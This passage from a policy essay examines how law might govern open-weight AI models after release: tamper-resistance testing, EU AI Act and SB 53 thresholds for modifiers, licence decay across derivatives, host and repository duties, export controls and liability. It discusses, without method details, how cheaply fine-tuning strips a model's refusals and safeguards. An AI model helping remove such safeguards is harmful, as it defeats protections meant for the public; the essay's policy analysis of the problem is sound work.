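TamperBench comes closest to a ready-made test of refusals. A regulator could use it to limit how high a model's harm score may be after the strongest attack that leaves its general ability intact. All 21 models would fail any limit of 0.74 or below, including one with only 600 million weights that is unlikely to help anyone do serious harm. The rule would therefore make sense only for models with dangerous abilities.

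For filtered models, the law could require that restoring the missing knowledge take at least a set amount of fine-tuning, but the existing figures are too inconsistent to set that minimum. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments), while Glarou and Jaggi's caught up with an unfiltered model after only 100,000. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of recovery, so the gap is weak evidence of which filter was better. Both teams also compared their models with otherwise identical unfiltered ones. A developer of a leading model could hardly afford to train a second version just for a test.

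A better rule would use worst-case testing. It would set the adversary's budget in money and cap what the model can do after someone has spent that budget tampering with it. Developers could choose their own technique, and the regulator would revise the budget as computing power gets cheaper. Such a cap is plausible for biology once experts agree on the tests. For hacking, a strict cap could exclude models that defenders need, so the decision would depend as much on the balance between attack and defence as on tamper resistance.

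In the meantime, the law could require developers of the most capable models to record what they filtered, how much they removed and how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering but none gave these details precisely. Auditors could use such records to confirm that the developer had made an effort, but not that the model was safe.

Developers should not be the only ones to run the tests, because they have often overestimated their own defences. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or a government-approved independent laboratory could also run them. The testers would need early access to the weights, enough computing power to try many attacks on a very large model, and hazardous text to fine-tune it on. They would have to keep that text secret. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the material they had filtered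 out, even though they considered it fairly harmless. Secrecy would also stop developers from preparing a model for one known test, but it would make a failed result harder for a developer to check or challenge.

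## What duties fall on those who modify a model?

Most people who modify an open-weight model take on no duties under the main AI safety laws. Developers can't yet build safeguards that survive determined tampering, so lawmakers might try to regulate the people who tamper. The EU mainly regulates very large modifications, and California's SB 53 has an even higher threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes far too little computing power to reach either threshold. Licences could impose duties on people who make smaller modifications, but most popular models have licences that hardly restrict use.

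### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act recognises that people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

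Modifiers often don't know how much computing power was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The threshold is relative because the computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so using a third of the original computing power means training on about a third as much text. The threshold is lower for a small model, but training it on the same text also takes less computing power.

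A new provider's duties under Article 53 cover only the modification. The provider must document what it changed, and have a copyright policy and training summary for the data it added. If it publishes the result under a free and open-source licence and the model poses no systemic risk, it does not have to provide the documentation. The copyright policy and training summary are still required, but they have little to do with safety.

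The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk, because the European Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet all the duties in Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the code of practice requires safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. For most modifications, then, only the original developer has a safety duty.

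The Act applies only to someone who supplies a model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A person who modifies a model and runs it at home is not a provider, however large the modification.

A company can also become a provider without modifying a model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. A developer could use such an exclusion to pass its duties to a business that knows far less about how the model was made.

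### How far a small change falls below the threshold

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 80 books. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

If the model poses systemic risk and nobody outside the developer knows its total training compute, the EU threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 800,000 times more. The modifier would need to train on about 8 trillion tokens to reach it.

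| Test | Computing power needed | Multiple of the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU, model with systemic risk, training total unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 800,000 |
| EU, other general-purpose model, training total unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 8,000 |
| SB 53, counting only the modifier's own computing | 10^26 FLOP | About 24 million |

SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. This prevents a company from avoiding the law by splitting its training into stages. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so someone who modifies another company's model appears to need 10^26 FLOP of their own to be covered. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for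 Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the law does not cover most open-weight models anyway, because only a few models, all closed, are known or expected to exceed the threshold.

Removing safeguards takes far less than these amounts. The experiment that nearly eliminated refusals in a model of the same size cost less than $200. At $2 an hour for a processor that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $200 buys about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of the EU threshold for a model with systemic risk. Even O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore missing biology knowledge, which used 300 million tokens and a model of 6.9 billion weights, took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

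A small change can therefore remove a model's safeguards without making anyone a new duty holder under the compute test.

### Could the EU still act against a small modifier?

The compute test is only indicative, so the European Commission could decide that removing a dangerous model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a stricter reading, in which modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original computing power.

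When a developer claims that its model poses no systemic risk, the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. A modifier who removes safeguards could therefore also argue that the risk already existed. The Commission could reply that removing them increased the risk. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

More recent answers from the AI Office may leave more room for judgment. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties under this guidance may depend on how much the model is modified and who has operational control over the result.

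Other parts of the AI Act already cover some small modifiers. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes a company that puts a general-purpose model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand. The company is the provider of that AI system, even though another company made the model. Its duties depend on what kind of system it sells.

The EU's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material has no compute threshold either. Someone who lightly fine-tunes an image model and sells it as a tool for making these images would violate the ban. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban also covers deployers who use a system for this purpose. It addresses a narrow set of harms but sets a precedent for basing a modifier's duties on what the modified system does.

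### The case for a high threshold

The main argument for the EU's threshold is that nearly all modifications are harmless. The European Commission wants the vast majority of developers to build on existing models without an excessive burden. It currently expects few modifiers to become providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, though the number may grow as people use more computing power for modifications.

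At its recent daily rate, Alibaba's Qwen family alone gains about 70,000 derivatives a year on Hugging Face. Many derivatives are compressed copies or versions adapted to a particular job. If each one made its creator a provider, the AI Office's small staff could check only a tiny fraction of them. Many hobbyists and small companies would probably stop publishing their work, while people with harmful aims would ignore the rule.

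Lowering the threshold would also impose duties on the wrong people first, because computing power is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. A hospital that fine-tunes the same 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of medical records uses 100 times as much computing power as the modifier in the example. Someone who removes the model's refusals may use less than either, so any threshold low enough to cover that person would also cover the hospital.

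The high threshold is harder to defend when a modification makes a model much more capable. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building attacks on software, although both have the same base model. Under the guidelines, the original developer's further work on a model is part of that model's lifecycle, so Zhipu's duties would continue from one version to the next. If an outside company made the same improvement with less than a third of the original computing power, it would have no provider duties unless the Commission judged the change in capabilities significant, which these scores would give the Commission good reason to do.

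### Sorting modifications by kind

A regulator could instead classify modifications by the method used. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg under which system prompts, minor fine-tuning, and giving a model documents to consult would be insubstantial modifications. Major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and getting around a model's safeguards would be substantial.

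This approach would cover anyone who removed safeguards, however little computing power it took. But it would also cover someone who used human feedback to make a model more polite, and regulators would still have to decide which fine-tuning is minor.

A rule based on method also gives companies a reason to choose the method it treats more lightly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how this could happen under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, where a deployer that substantially modifies a system can become a provider. The deployer might change the system's behaviour through prompts instead of fine-tuning and argue that the modification was not substantial, even if the effect was the same.

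Model merging is difficult to classify by computing power because combining the weights of existing models takes almost no new training. When the European Commission decides whether a merged model has passed 10^25 FLOP, it includes the computing power used to train the original models. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore exceed that limit. It is less clear whether someone who only merged them becomes the provider.

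In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. The Commission leaves the computing power used to train the original model out of the new model's total, so the new model can gain much of the original's ability with a far smaller total.

### Licences and use policies as private duties

A developer can also try to impose duties on modifiers through a licence, which sets legal conditions on using and sharing the model, and an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. If every modifier had to pass these terms on, anyone who received a modified copy would also be bound by them, even where the law imposed no duties.

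Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 106 (21.2%) had a use policy. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 61.4% of the models. A model's popularity had almost no relation to how much safety information its card contained.

The researchers did not count the use policy for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would raise the share of sampled models with a policy to about 40%, but a modifier who read only the model card and licence would not learn of the policy.

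Even a clearly displayed policy may not be enforceable. A permissive licence takes effect without the user's agreement, but a separate policy generally needs the user's consent or something legally equivalent. US courts have been sceptical of terms that users can see only by following a link. The licence may also contradict the policy. Apache 2.0, for example, grants such broad rights to use and redistribute a model that it leaves little room for a list of prohibited uses.

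The licence may have a weak legal basis. Open-source licences rely mainly on copyright, which requires human authorship, and Chae and colleagues consider model weights less likely than source code to qualify for it. No court has settled the question. Even if the licence is valid, ending it may achieve little. A user who breaks the use policy for Meta's Llama 4 can lose the licence but still has the weights.

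Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models so that the licence includes the use policy. This would resolve the contradiction, but the result would no longer be open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which forbids restrictions on fields of use. The European Commission, however, lets a licence restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights and still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, provided the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A developer could therefore add a narrow safety clause without taking on more paperwork. The clause would mostly influence companies that want to stay within the law.

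### How restrictions disappear as people modify models

Private duties can bind later modifiers only if those modifiers can find out about them. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on an October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories. They used software to classify licences and identify more than a million links between models and their derivatives. They then traced the descendants of original models whose licences restricted harmful uses.

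The share of descendants that still displayed these restrictions halved every 1.31 rounds of modification, leaving about 59% after one round, 35% after two and 20% after three. These figures are approximate because they come from a curve fitted to the data. A restriction that is no longer displayed may still be legally binding.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the public record is good enough to determine a model's status, and report a limit of seven generations. A derivative that displays no restriction can pass this test if it has a clear permissive licence and well-documented ancestors, while one that displays a restriction can fail if an ancestor's licence is missing. The share that passed was 38% after one generation, 26% after six and 9% after seven. The researchers chose to set the limit where the share first fell to 20% or less. With a cut-off of 40%, the limit would be one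 generation.

The losses in the first step probably matter more in practice than the limit at seven, because few downloads are of models that have been modified more than once.

Merging models adds to the confusion about licences. Makers of merged models chose a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when the parents included both restricted and unrestricted models, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

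### What machine-readable declarations would change

Ordinary software comes with better records of what it was built from. A Python package lists the packages it needs in a machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model contains its parent's altered weights and may not name the parent at all. Xu and colleagues compared the two by studying packages that depend on software with strict sharing conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of the licences fell from 1 to 0.42 over two steps, then mostly levelled off. The comparison is rough because strict software licences and bans on harmful uses are different kinds of restriction.

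Xu and colleagues then simulated a platform that made modifiers fix missing licence information. Under one rule, a model without a clear licence inherited its ancestors' terms. The limit stayed at about seven generations even when the platform applied this rule to half of the models with missing information, because many family trees contain no clear terms to inherit.

Under the other rule, every modifier also had to declare terms when there were none to inherit. This moved the average limit to 8.5 generations when the rule covered half of those models, and to nearly 20 when it covered three quarters. The second figure is very uncertain, with results ranging from 8 to more than 30.

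These gains depend partly on the simulation's default of labelling a model restricted when it had nothing to inherit. This default makes the record complete, but it doesn't show what the original developer intended or whether anyone will obey the label.

Hugging Face's parent tags are machine-readable, but many records are incomplete. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest registries of derivatives, cryptographic signatures and information embedded in the weights. These methods are still immature. Registries and signatures seem easier to adopt than embedded marks, because someone who can change the weights might also be able to damage the marks.

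### What a modifier could reasonably owe

Disclosing a model's ancestry is the easiest duty to justify, because the modifier normally knows which model it started from. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" template with fields for the parent model and its version, any merging or further training, and other models whose outputs helped to train the new one. The full template is several pages long, and a hobbyist who has compressed a model is unlikely to complete it. A legal minimum could cover only the parent and its version, what the modifier changed, and whether anyone tested the result for safety.

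Ancestry records would help people find affected derivatives when someone discovers a flaw in the parent model. They would also reduce the kind of confusion caused by re-uploaded copies of GLM-5.2 that kept NVIDIA's description. Under the template, a modifier may refer to the parent's safety card but may not copy it word for word, and must update or replace information that no longer applies.

A duty to retest needs tighter limits. Chae and colleagues recommend at least a spot check after any fine-tuning, since a parent model's safety properties do not automatically carry over to the modified version. This is good practice because fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, and an honest modifier may not notice. But a legal duty to retest would be excessive for small models that could do little harm even without safeguards. The law could limit the duty to derivatives of models with systemic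 risk.

The kind of test should depend on what the modifier changed. If the original developer properly tested a version without refusals before release, retesting the model after a modifier removes them would reveal little new about its worst-case abilities. The modifier would mainly need to warn users that the safeguards were gone. But specialised training in biology or hacking could give the model abilities that the original test did not cover, so a modifier who adds such training to an already dangerous model should retest those abilities before publishing the result.

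The Commission could move towards this approach by adding signs of a significant change that do not depend on computing power, such as a large increase in a dangerous ability. This would require a cheap standard test, because few modifiers could afford full worst-case testing.

Disclosure has weaknesses too. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report selectively, and that long forms can crowd out more useful information. But because the weights are public, outsiders can test a maker's claim that a derivative still refuses harmful requests. Declared changes could also help a court decide whether someone had substantially modified a product. A duty to disclose would be easiest to enforce through the platforms where modifiers publish their work, and it would not reach people who keep a dangerous derivative to themselves.

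## What duties fall on those who host, run or distribute copies?

Hosts keep some control over an open-weight model after its developer can no longer control it, because many people reach the model through a host's website or machines. A repository, such as Hugging Face, ModelScope or GitHub, stores weights for download. A model service runs the weights itself and sends customers the answers, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2. A computing supplier rents out machines, and the customer decides what to run on them. EU law requires repositories to deal with illegal material once someone reports it, but an American attempt to make computing suppliers identify their foreign customers never took effect.

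| Host | Observe | Change | Stop | Decide who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Uploads and download counts, but not use | The model's page, but not copies already downloaded | Downloads from its own site | New downloaders only |
| Model service | Customers' requests and the model's answers | The version, instructions and filters it runs | Its own copy | Its own customers |
| Computing supplier | Accounts, payments and machine use, but usually not content | Nothing inside the customer's copy | The rented machine | Its own customers |

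One company can play several of these roles. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face offers free downloads, runs models for paying customers and charges by the hour for hardware. The company had to decide which of its powers to use in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for hate speech. Kilcher had already used the model to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board.

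Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the online demo and one-click deployment. These changes would have made the model harder for casual visitors to run but left the weights available. Hugging Face staff eventually blocked all access. The company had no content policy for such a case at the time.

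### A file and a tool

One user objected to the removal because "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and a file containing content, and that each aspect makes moderation difficult.

Models memorise some of their training data. GPT-J, the model that Kilcher fine-tuned, can reproduce at least 1% of the data it was trained on. Gorwa and Veale see little difference between hosting a model from which anyone can easily extract an illegal text or image and hosting a compressed file of the same material. But a model can also combine facts from several sources into something nobody has written, such as a profile of a private person. A repository can't find such content by searching the weights, and it often has no access to the training data. The problem may be discovered only after many people have used the model.

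Judging a model as a tool requires predicting how strangers will use it. The same GPT-4chan weights could help researchers detect toxic speech or help someone run a harassment campaign. A model can also do more harm than a single post, since one image model can produce any number of abusive pictures.

Repositories partly avoid this difficulty by judging a model by its evident purpose. GitHub's rules prohibit projects designed to create non-consensual intimate images, and Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people in it. Such rules work well for a model whose page advertises fake nudes of a named actress, but they are much harder to apply to a general language model that doesn't refuse requests, because its maker can honestly describe it as useful for research.

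Rules also vary between platforms. Of the 11 marketplaces that Gorwa and Veale compared in November 2023, nine had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than models' outputs and uses. Shoggoth Systems, one of the two without a policy, was a peer-to-peer network in an unknown jurisdiction, so it was unclear who could receive a complaint.

### What happens when someone reports a model

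The EU's Digital Services Act requires every hosting service, however small, to let people report illegal content electronically. Suppose a woman in France finds a downloadable model that a stranger has trained on her photographs to produce sexual images of her. Under Article 16, her notice should give the model's exact location and explain why it is illegal. If a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the notice counts as giving the host actual knowledge of it. The host can then lose its protection from liability unless it quickly removes the model or blocks access to it. A host that removes or blocks the model must normally tell the uploader why.

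The duty covers the copy at the address she reported. Anyone who has already downloaded the model can upload it again under another name, and she would then have to find that copy and send another notice. The Act does not let governments impose a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must look for systemic risks themselves and reduce them. Hugging Face has 13 million users in total, so it is probably far below that threshold. Setting the threshold by audience size makes sense for social media, but audience size is a poor measure of a repository's importance because one downloader can serve a model to millions of people.

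The Act's larger limitation is that it depends on other laws to define what is illegal. Removing a model's refusals is not generally an offence, so a notice about one of the thousands of language models altered in this way would not usually oblige a repository to act. The same is true of a notice about GLM-5.3's hacking abilities.

### Laws against models made for sexual abuse

Lawmakers have gone furthest with models for making sexual images of children. British law already treats some computer-generated images as indecent "pseudo-photographs", and the definition includes data that can be converted into one. Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could fall within that definition under some conditions.

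The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. A possession offence suits published weights unusually well because it places a duty on every holder and does not depend on finding the original developer. But it is fair only when a model has almost no legitimate use. A similar offence for general models that are good at hacking would criminalise people who use them to defend computer systems.

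The main US federal law in this area, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, covers intimate images, including those made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The Act does not give that person a right to have a model removed, because a model is not an intimate image.

The EU's new ban on systems that generate such material may help the woman in France. If the ban covers the weights she found, she can cite a specific prohibition in her notice, and the repository will find it harder to argue that the model's legality is unclear.

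### From Civitai to Hugging Face

In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the image-model marketplace Civitai banned models made to depict real people. Before the ban, users had begun organising on Discord to save the models, and Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the files. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

The advance notice was considerate to uploaders, but it also gave other users time to copy the models. Removal still made the models less visible to Civitai's audience. Many of them moved to another well-known company with a content policy, so they stayed within reach of the law, but the second host had to identify them again from scratch.

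Repositories could shorten that work by sharing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Exact copies have the same hash, so a platform could automatically recognise a model that another platform had removed. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does the ordinary compression that many re-uploaders apply. Hash sharing would therefore catch careless re-uploads but not files deliberately altered to avoid detection.

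### Services that run the model

A model service has all four powers over the copy it runs, so it could carry out most of an operator's duties for that copy. Truth on the Market opposes most restrictions on open models but agrees that firms providing access are often best positioned to act.

Those logs might help investigators after a cyberattack. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other that autumn. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool (a program for probing computer defences) powered by a DeepSeek model. Investigators can ask a service for the requests an attacker sent to such a model through it, but if the attacker ran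 a private copy, the requests are only on the attacker's own machines.

At a minimum, services could reasonably be required to report serious incidents and act on credible reports of abuse. Those that offer models with dangerous abilities could also have to monitor use and keep logs for a limited time. Blanket filtering is harder to justify, because it could make hosted open models as unhelpful to defenders as the commercial APIs that blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

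Identity checks could reduce that conflict by letting a service place fewer restrictions on a verified hospital security team than on an anonymous customer. But customers would lose some privacy, and criminals can get around the checks with stolen identities or another company's account. The checks are therefore better suited to a few high-risk abilities than to all requests, including routine ones such as help with a spreadsheet.

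### Suppliers of rented computing

A computing supplier knows who pays for a machine and how heavily they use it, but it usually has no right to read what runs on it and may lack the technical means. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. The proposal never became a final rule, and the executive order behind the reporting requirement has since been revoked.

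Such a rule is more practical because the hardware for AI is concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI models need. The United States and China together had 49 regions with these processors, and the rest of the world had 52. An agreement among a few governments could therefore cover much of the rented hardware capable of running the largest models.

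But a rule aimed at large training runs would miss most of what matters after a model is published. Removing a model's refusals takes little computing power, and renting one server for an afternoon is an ordinary purchase. The supplier could record the customer's name, which would help a later investigation, but would have little reason to suspect anything at the time.

Gomes proposes building part of the control into the chips. In attestation, a chip produces cryptographic evidence about the work it is doing, and a system could limit the computing power available to any work that lacks this evidence. This could reveal large-scale uses that a supplier can't recognise from its billing records. It would not affect the many older chips already in use, and it raises questions about civil liberties, as Gomes acknowledges.

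### Export controls after publication

Export controls require a government licence to send certain items or technology abroad. The US government has so far not applied them to published weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a January 2025 rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but not open-weight models. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay unrelated to Gomes's paper, the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks". In May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the rule.

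Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* also gives a practical reason for the exemption, which is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. Khawam nevertheless argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where a few companies control supply. The obvious candidates are hosted access, computing hardware and dealings with particular companies, which differ a good deal in how much control remains.

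Hosted access is easy to switch off, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed, but the legal basis for ordering a shutdown is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the June order to Anthropic treated API access as a controlled release of technology. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that cloud computing had counted as a service outside the rules. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in June, would give the department explicit power over remote access to controlled items.

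Even with clear legal authority, this control would be much less effective for an open model. If the US government stopped American services from running GLM-5.2 for foreign customers, those customers could download the model and use a service elsewhere. The control would mainly delay people who could not arrange another machine.

Controls on chips and rented machines keep more of their effect after the weights are public, because hardware remains scarce. They limit how many people can run a very large model at once and how quickly its successor can be trained. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that in the short term the US decision to sell NVIDIA's H200 chips to China helps Chinese companies make up their shortage of computing power for training. Smuggling also weakens these controls. Gomes cites an American case against a network that moved at least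 $160 million of restricted NVIDIA chips in about seven months. But smugglers have to obtain and ship each chip, whereas one leaked or published set of weights can supply everyone.

Restrictions on particular companies have had little effect on their published models. Zhipu is on the US Entity List, which limits what others may supply to it without a licence. It still published GLM-5.2, and NVIDIA, an American company, uploaded a compressed version.

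A stronger measure would target the hosts. According to a Lawfare article, the Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order could remove these models from the most convenient repositories and services. It would also affect many people outside China, since most new derivatives are built on Chinese models. To avoid liability, a repository would have to trace the origins of models whose pages don't state them, or remove any whose origins were in doubt.

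Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that export controls would force developers to check users' identities and so end open access. That objection is correct for controls on publication itself, because a download open to anyone is open to foreigners. Beijing may face the same choice between export controls and open access. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could hold back future releases but not the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already abroad.

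### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

The chairmen of two House committees published their report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They examined documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. These proposals have no legal force.

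The chairmen's approach places duties on users the government can already influence. A federal contractor has to answer questions about its software if it wants the contract, and an electricity company has a regulator. Neither duty requires control over copies elsewhere. The chairmen compare the problem with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Acting early on AI models could avoid some of the expense of replacing them later.

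However, a model is harder to find than a radio mast. As the House Homeland Security Committee notes, someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin. A bill of materials would help only if each supplier knew what it had received, and many published derivatives have incomplete records or lack their original licence terms. Contractors could be required to use models with a documented ancestry, which would be easier to check than a promise that no Chinese model was involved.

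The report also combines two risks that need different remedies. Keeping Chinese models out of a power company's control room could protect the company from hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier. But it would not stop an attacker from using GLM-5.3 against the company, and barring the company's defenders from comparable tools could leave them worse off. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would instead rely on mandatory safety tests for all models. A government may still have security reasons to restrict a supplier whose model passes.

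### Could a model have a steward?

The EU has already created a category of duty holder for software that has no ordinary manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes manufacturers responsible for the security of digital products, but volunteers write much of the free software in those products, often with a foundation's support. Under the Act, such a supporting organisation is an "open-source software steward", meaning a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for the development of particular free and open-source software intended for commercial use and helps to keep it viable.

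A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, encourage developers to report and fix vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. It does not face administrative fines. These duties apply from 11 December 2027 under the Act as adopted.

The steward category, as currently defined, would fit few open-weight models. The Act defines free and open-source software as having openly shared source code, and many developers publish weights without the code and data used to make them. A company that publishes a model to attract paying customers looks more like a manufacturer than a steward. According to the Act's preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market, so Hugging Face would not acquire these duties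 just by storing someone's weights.

Lawmakers could create a similar role for models. A steward for a widely used model family could receive reports of flaws, keep a list of known derivatives, warn their makers and recommend a safer version. It could do all this without control over private copies. Exempting stewards from fines would encourage a university or non-profit to volunteer, but would leave the authorities with little recourse against a careless steward.

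The comparison with software fails when the problem is what a model can do. A software steward can coordinate a patch, and users have a reason to install it because the flaw exposes them to attack. People who want to misuse a model have no such reason to replace it with a safer version. Abandoned models also have no steward to hold the duties, because an organisation becomes a steward by providing support. Strangers kept sharing WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, but distributing the model didn't commit any of them to supporting it long term.

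### Displacement, private copies and small hosts

Gomes objects to restricting access mainly because people will move to places with less oversight. Employees may use unapproved tools, companies may turn to foreign providers, and others may run models on their own computers with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly argues that the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models helped Chinese open-weight developers.

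This evidence makes displacement likely but is little help in estimating its size. The survey concerns office workers who want convenient chatbots, and suspicion is a weak measure of use. The move from Civitai to Hugging Face is more relevant, but those models stayed on a mainstream site. MacCarthy expects that outlawing models that fail safety tests would push them into something like the dark web, where ordinary companies would avoid them. He considers offshore facilities the real enforcement problem. A takedown could plausibly reduce casual misuse while making the remaining users harder to observe. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a model built to make abuse images, but much less clearly so for a general model with millions of legitimate users. Gomes suggests offering subsidised access to monitored services so that more users can be observed.

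Duties on hosts don't affect someone who already has the weights and runs them at home. Hosts can still reduce how many more people get the weights, and they can provide evidence about people who use their services.

A duty to test every model before publication would cost repositories so much that they would stop hosting hobbyists' models for free. Repositories could more easily meet a duty to respond to notices about models they host, show which model each one's uploader says it was built from, and keep records of what they remove. They could review only capable and widely downloaded models more closely, and share the results so that smaller hosts don't have to repeat the work.

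The Digital Services Act offers a precedent for adjusting duties to size. It exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover from its additional duties for online platforms, but still requires them to handle notices of illegal content. Exempting small hosts of models from all duties would be risky because uploaders could move a banned model to a host small enough to be exempt. A two-person repository can reasonably skip routine testing, but it should still have to take down a model once an authority has identified it as illegal.

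## Who is liable when a freely published model causes harm?

Under European Union law, a business that sells a product built on a free model will usually have to compensate anyone the product injures. The model's developer may also have to pay if it published the weights as part of its business. In the United States, a court could find a developer negligent for publishing a model, but a negligence claim is hard to win when the harm came from a stranger's deliberate crime.

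A developer can be held liable even if it no longer controls any copy. A continuing duty, such as monitoring, requires someone who can still carry it out, whereas liability requires a past act and a link between that act and the harm. The developer acted when it trained the model and uploaded the weights, and losing control later does not change that. But compensation leaves the remaining copies as dangerous as before, and it helps only victims who can trace their injury to a particular model and to someone who can pay.

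### When a model is a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 law and, after a correction in May 2026, covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Each member state must write it into national law. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

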